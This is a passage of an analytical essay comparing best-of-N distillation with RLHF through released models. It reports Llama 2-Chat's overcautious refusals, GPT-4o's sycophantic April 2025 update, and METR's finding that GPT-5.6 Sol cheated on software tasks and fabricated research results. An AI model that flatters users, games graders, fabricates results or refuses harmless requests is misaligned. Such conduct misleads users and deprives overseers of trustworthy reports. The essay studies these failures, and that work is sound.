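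The third version got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from the second version. In later rounds, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures. They attribute the loss of rhyming ability to forgetting. A reward model that scored rhymed poems barely higher than unrhymed ones could have had the same effect, because selection would then have done little to favor rhyme.

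Meta also had to adjust its sampling temperature, and found that 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for drawing 10 to 100 answers from the RLHF model. Higher temperatures help when training has narrowed the model's answers, but they also weaken the protection against rare exploits. If a model choosing between two options picks one of them 1% of the time, a temperature of 1.25 raises that to about 2.5%. An exploit that needs three such unlikely choices in a row becomes about fifteen times as likely, before best-of-N selects anything.

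The researchers drew 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts. Across the RLHF versions, the answers to factual prompts became nearly uniform even at higher temperatures, while the answers to creative prompts kept more of their variety. Uniform answers are mostly an improvement when a question has one correct answer.

Meta used only its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, to generate samples for selection, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected samples. A small model trained this way can learn an exploit that it would never have produced itself, so the limit on an exploit's frequency is N times its frequency in the large model. Touvron and colleagues leave the effects of this distillation to future work.

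### How Meta looked for reward hacking

Touvron and colleagues kept public preference data in the reward model's training mix partly to prevent reward hacking. They also added a KL penalty to PPO to prevent it, with a coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They used held-out prompts to decide when to stop PPO training.

They also scored the models with a more general reward model they had trained on public preference data, to check for a gap between score and quality. They had "not yet observed any such divergence" and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping. This is the most favourable report from a developer that relied heavily on best-of-N distillation. But the check was not fully independent, because the helpfulness reward model was also trained partly on public preference data. Errors common in those data could have raised both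 scores.

Llama 2-Chat did less well against ChatGPT when judged by GPT-4 or by people than when scored by Meta's own reward models. The latest version's win rate was still above 60% with GPT-4 as the judge. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of those that were not ties. The evaluations used different prompts, and some of the GPT-4 comparisons concerned safety, so the figures do not measure overoptimisation. They are what one would expect if the reward model's scores partly reflected biases of its own.

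Meta also admits that its safety tuning sometimes went too far, making the model refuse harmless requests or add too many warnings. A safety reward model that overrates refusals would encourage this under either training method. But Meta used other safety techniques too, including fine-tuning the model on answers it wrote under a cautious prompt, and any of them could have contributed.

### Gemma and the move to mixed rewards

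Google has used a version of BOND, Sessa and colleagues' method related to best-of-N distillation, in a released model family. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) from Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, Gemma 3 learned from a large instruction-tuned teacher after pretraining, then went through what the team calls a reinforcement learning phase. That phase used improved versions of BOND and of two weight-averaging methods, WARM for reward models and WARP for policies.

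The rewards also came from a mix of sources. Some came from reward models based on human feedback, and others from running the model's code or comparing its mathematics answers with known solutions, for which the team cites the 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The team does not discuss reward hacking in its description of this training.

Its test results show why approval and accuracy need separate measurements.

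| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating (human votes) | 1220 | 1338 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 55.6% | 89.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, keeping to a supplied document | 62.4% | 74.9% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 9.2% | 10.0% |

A lead of 118 rating points means that voters should prefer Gemma 3 to Gemma 2 about two-thirds of the time. Gemma 3 was much better at mathematics, where answers could be checked during training, and better at staying faithful to a document, but it hardly improved at recalling facts. None of this is evidence of hacking, and voters may have liked the real improvements. But the Arena rating could not have shown whether a model had only learned to sound more convincing, as happened with the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained on Arena votes.

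The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives less detail than Gemma 3's report. It describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with a new mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It does not mention BOND or reward hacking. Google may still use BOND, but outsiders cannot tell how much of Gemma 4's behaviour comes from it.

Some developers avoid learned rewards where they can. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a program checks every answer. Mellum2's developers chose this method partly because noise in a learned reward model could dominate the training signal. Unlike distilling best-of-N, checking answers with a program avoids the errors that a reward model learns from raters, but it works only for tasks that a program can grade.

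### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of a failure that reached users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the model's previous version the next day.

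OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates by fine-tuning a model on good answers from people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

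This is reward hacking in a product, or very close to it. Users press thumbs-up partly because an answer pleases them, so the signal was misspecified in the same direction as the preference data that Sharma and colleagues studied. Training then increased the behaviour that the signal overrated. But OpenAI does not isolate how much the signal contributed, and it says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

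This account does not depend on the policy gradient. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and half flatter the user. The primary signal gives corrections 1.0 and flattery 0.6, while user feedback gives corrections 0.2 and flattery 1.0. The developer ranks answers by a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on user feedback | Score of corrections | Score of flattery | Flattery under best-of-8 | Flattery under ideal RLHF, β = 0.1 |
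|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 99.6% | 69% |

A small change in the weights reverses the ranking. A student that copied best-of-8 would go from almost never flattering to almost always flattering, while ideal RLHF would change less. The switch would be less abrupt with real answers, which vary more. But a developer who had replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-N distillation could still have released a model with the same failure, or perhaps a worse one.

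The tests before release missed the sycophancy for a related reason. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it rewarded much the same qualities as the new training signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

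The same gap in testing would hide sycophancy in a model trained to imitate selected answers. A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased someone but not why, and this model would also please people partly by helping them and partly by flattering them.

### Cheating in 2026

Recent disclosures mostly concern a different kind of hacking. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

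METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results in its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World.

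These findings show that reward hacking remains a problem in advanced models. They are weak evidence about RLHF itself, because METR measured cheating on coding tasks, not against a learned model of human preferences. A model may have learned to cheat from flawed automatic graders during training, or from examples of cheating in its fine-tuning data, as in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. The results do not distinguish between these causes, so they cannot show that imitation would have prevented the cheating.

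### Why released models cannot settle the comparison

Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4o differ in too many other ways for Meta's reassuring report and OpenAI's failure to show that imitation is safer. Llama 2-Chat's final version also went through PPO, and GPT-4o's training included imitation of answers from existing models. Gemma 3 imitated a teacher model before its reinforcement learning phase. If the teacher had already learned to flatter, Gemma 3 could have picked up some of that flattery before BOND began.

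Names also don't help much in telling the methods apart. Meta counts rejection sampling as reinforcement learning, Google describes BOND the same way, and users of text-davinci-002 mistook its imitation training for RLHF. Sorting models by what their developers or users call the method could therefore put the same technique on both sides of the comparison.

The companies also used different preference data, model sizes and amounts of optimisation. A model trained lightly on good comparisons may behave better than one trained hard on poor ones, regardless of the algorithm. Testing the weak form of the claim requires comparing models at equal optimisation, which outsiders cannot do without the proxy scores.

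Disclosure is also selective. GPT-4o's sycophancy became public after people had used the update for several days, but a developer that catches a similar problem before release may never mention it. If two methods failed equally often, but developers disclosed half of one method's failures and a tenth of the other's, the first would appear to fail five times as often. Developers can also have some control over outside evaluations. METR reports that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information.

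A developer can remove many of these differences by training both ways from one starting model. Google DeepMind did this when it compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, but it did not match the two on proxy reward. Meta could compare a Llama 2-Chat checkpoint after rejection sampling with the same model after PPO. That would show what further optimisation with PPO adds, but the second model would have had more training against the reward. To separate the effect of the method from the amount of optimisation, Meta would also have to continue rejection sampling from the same checkpoint until that model matched the PPO model on proxy reward, and then have people check the answers carefully.
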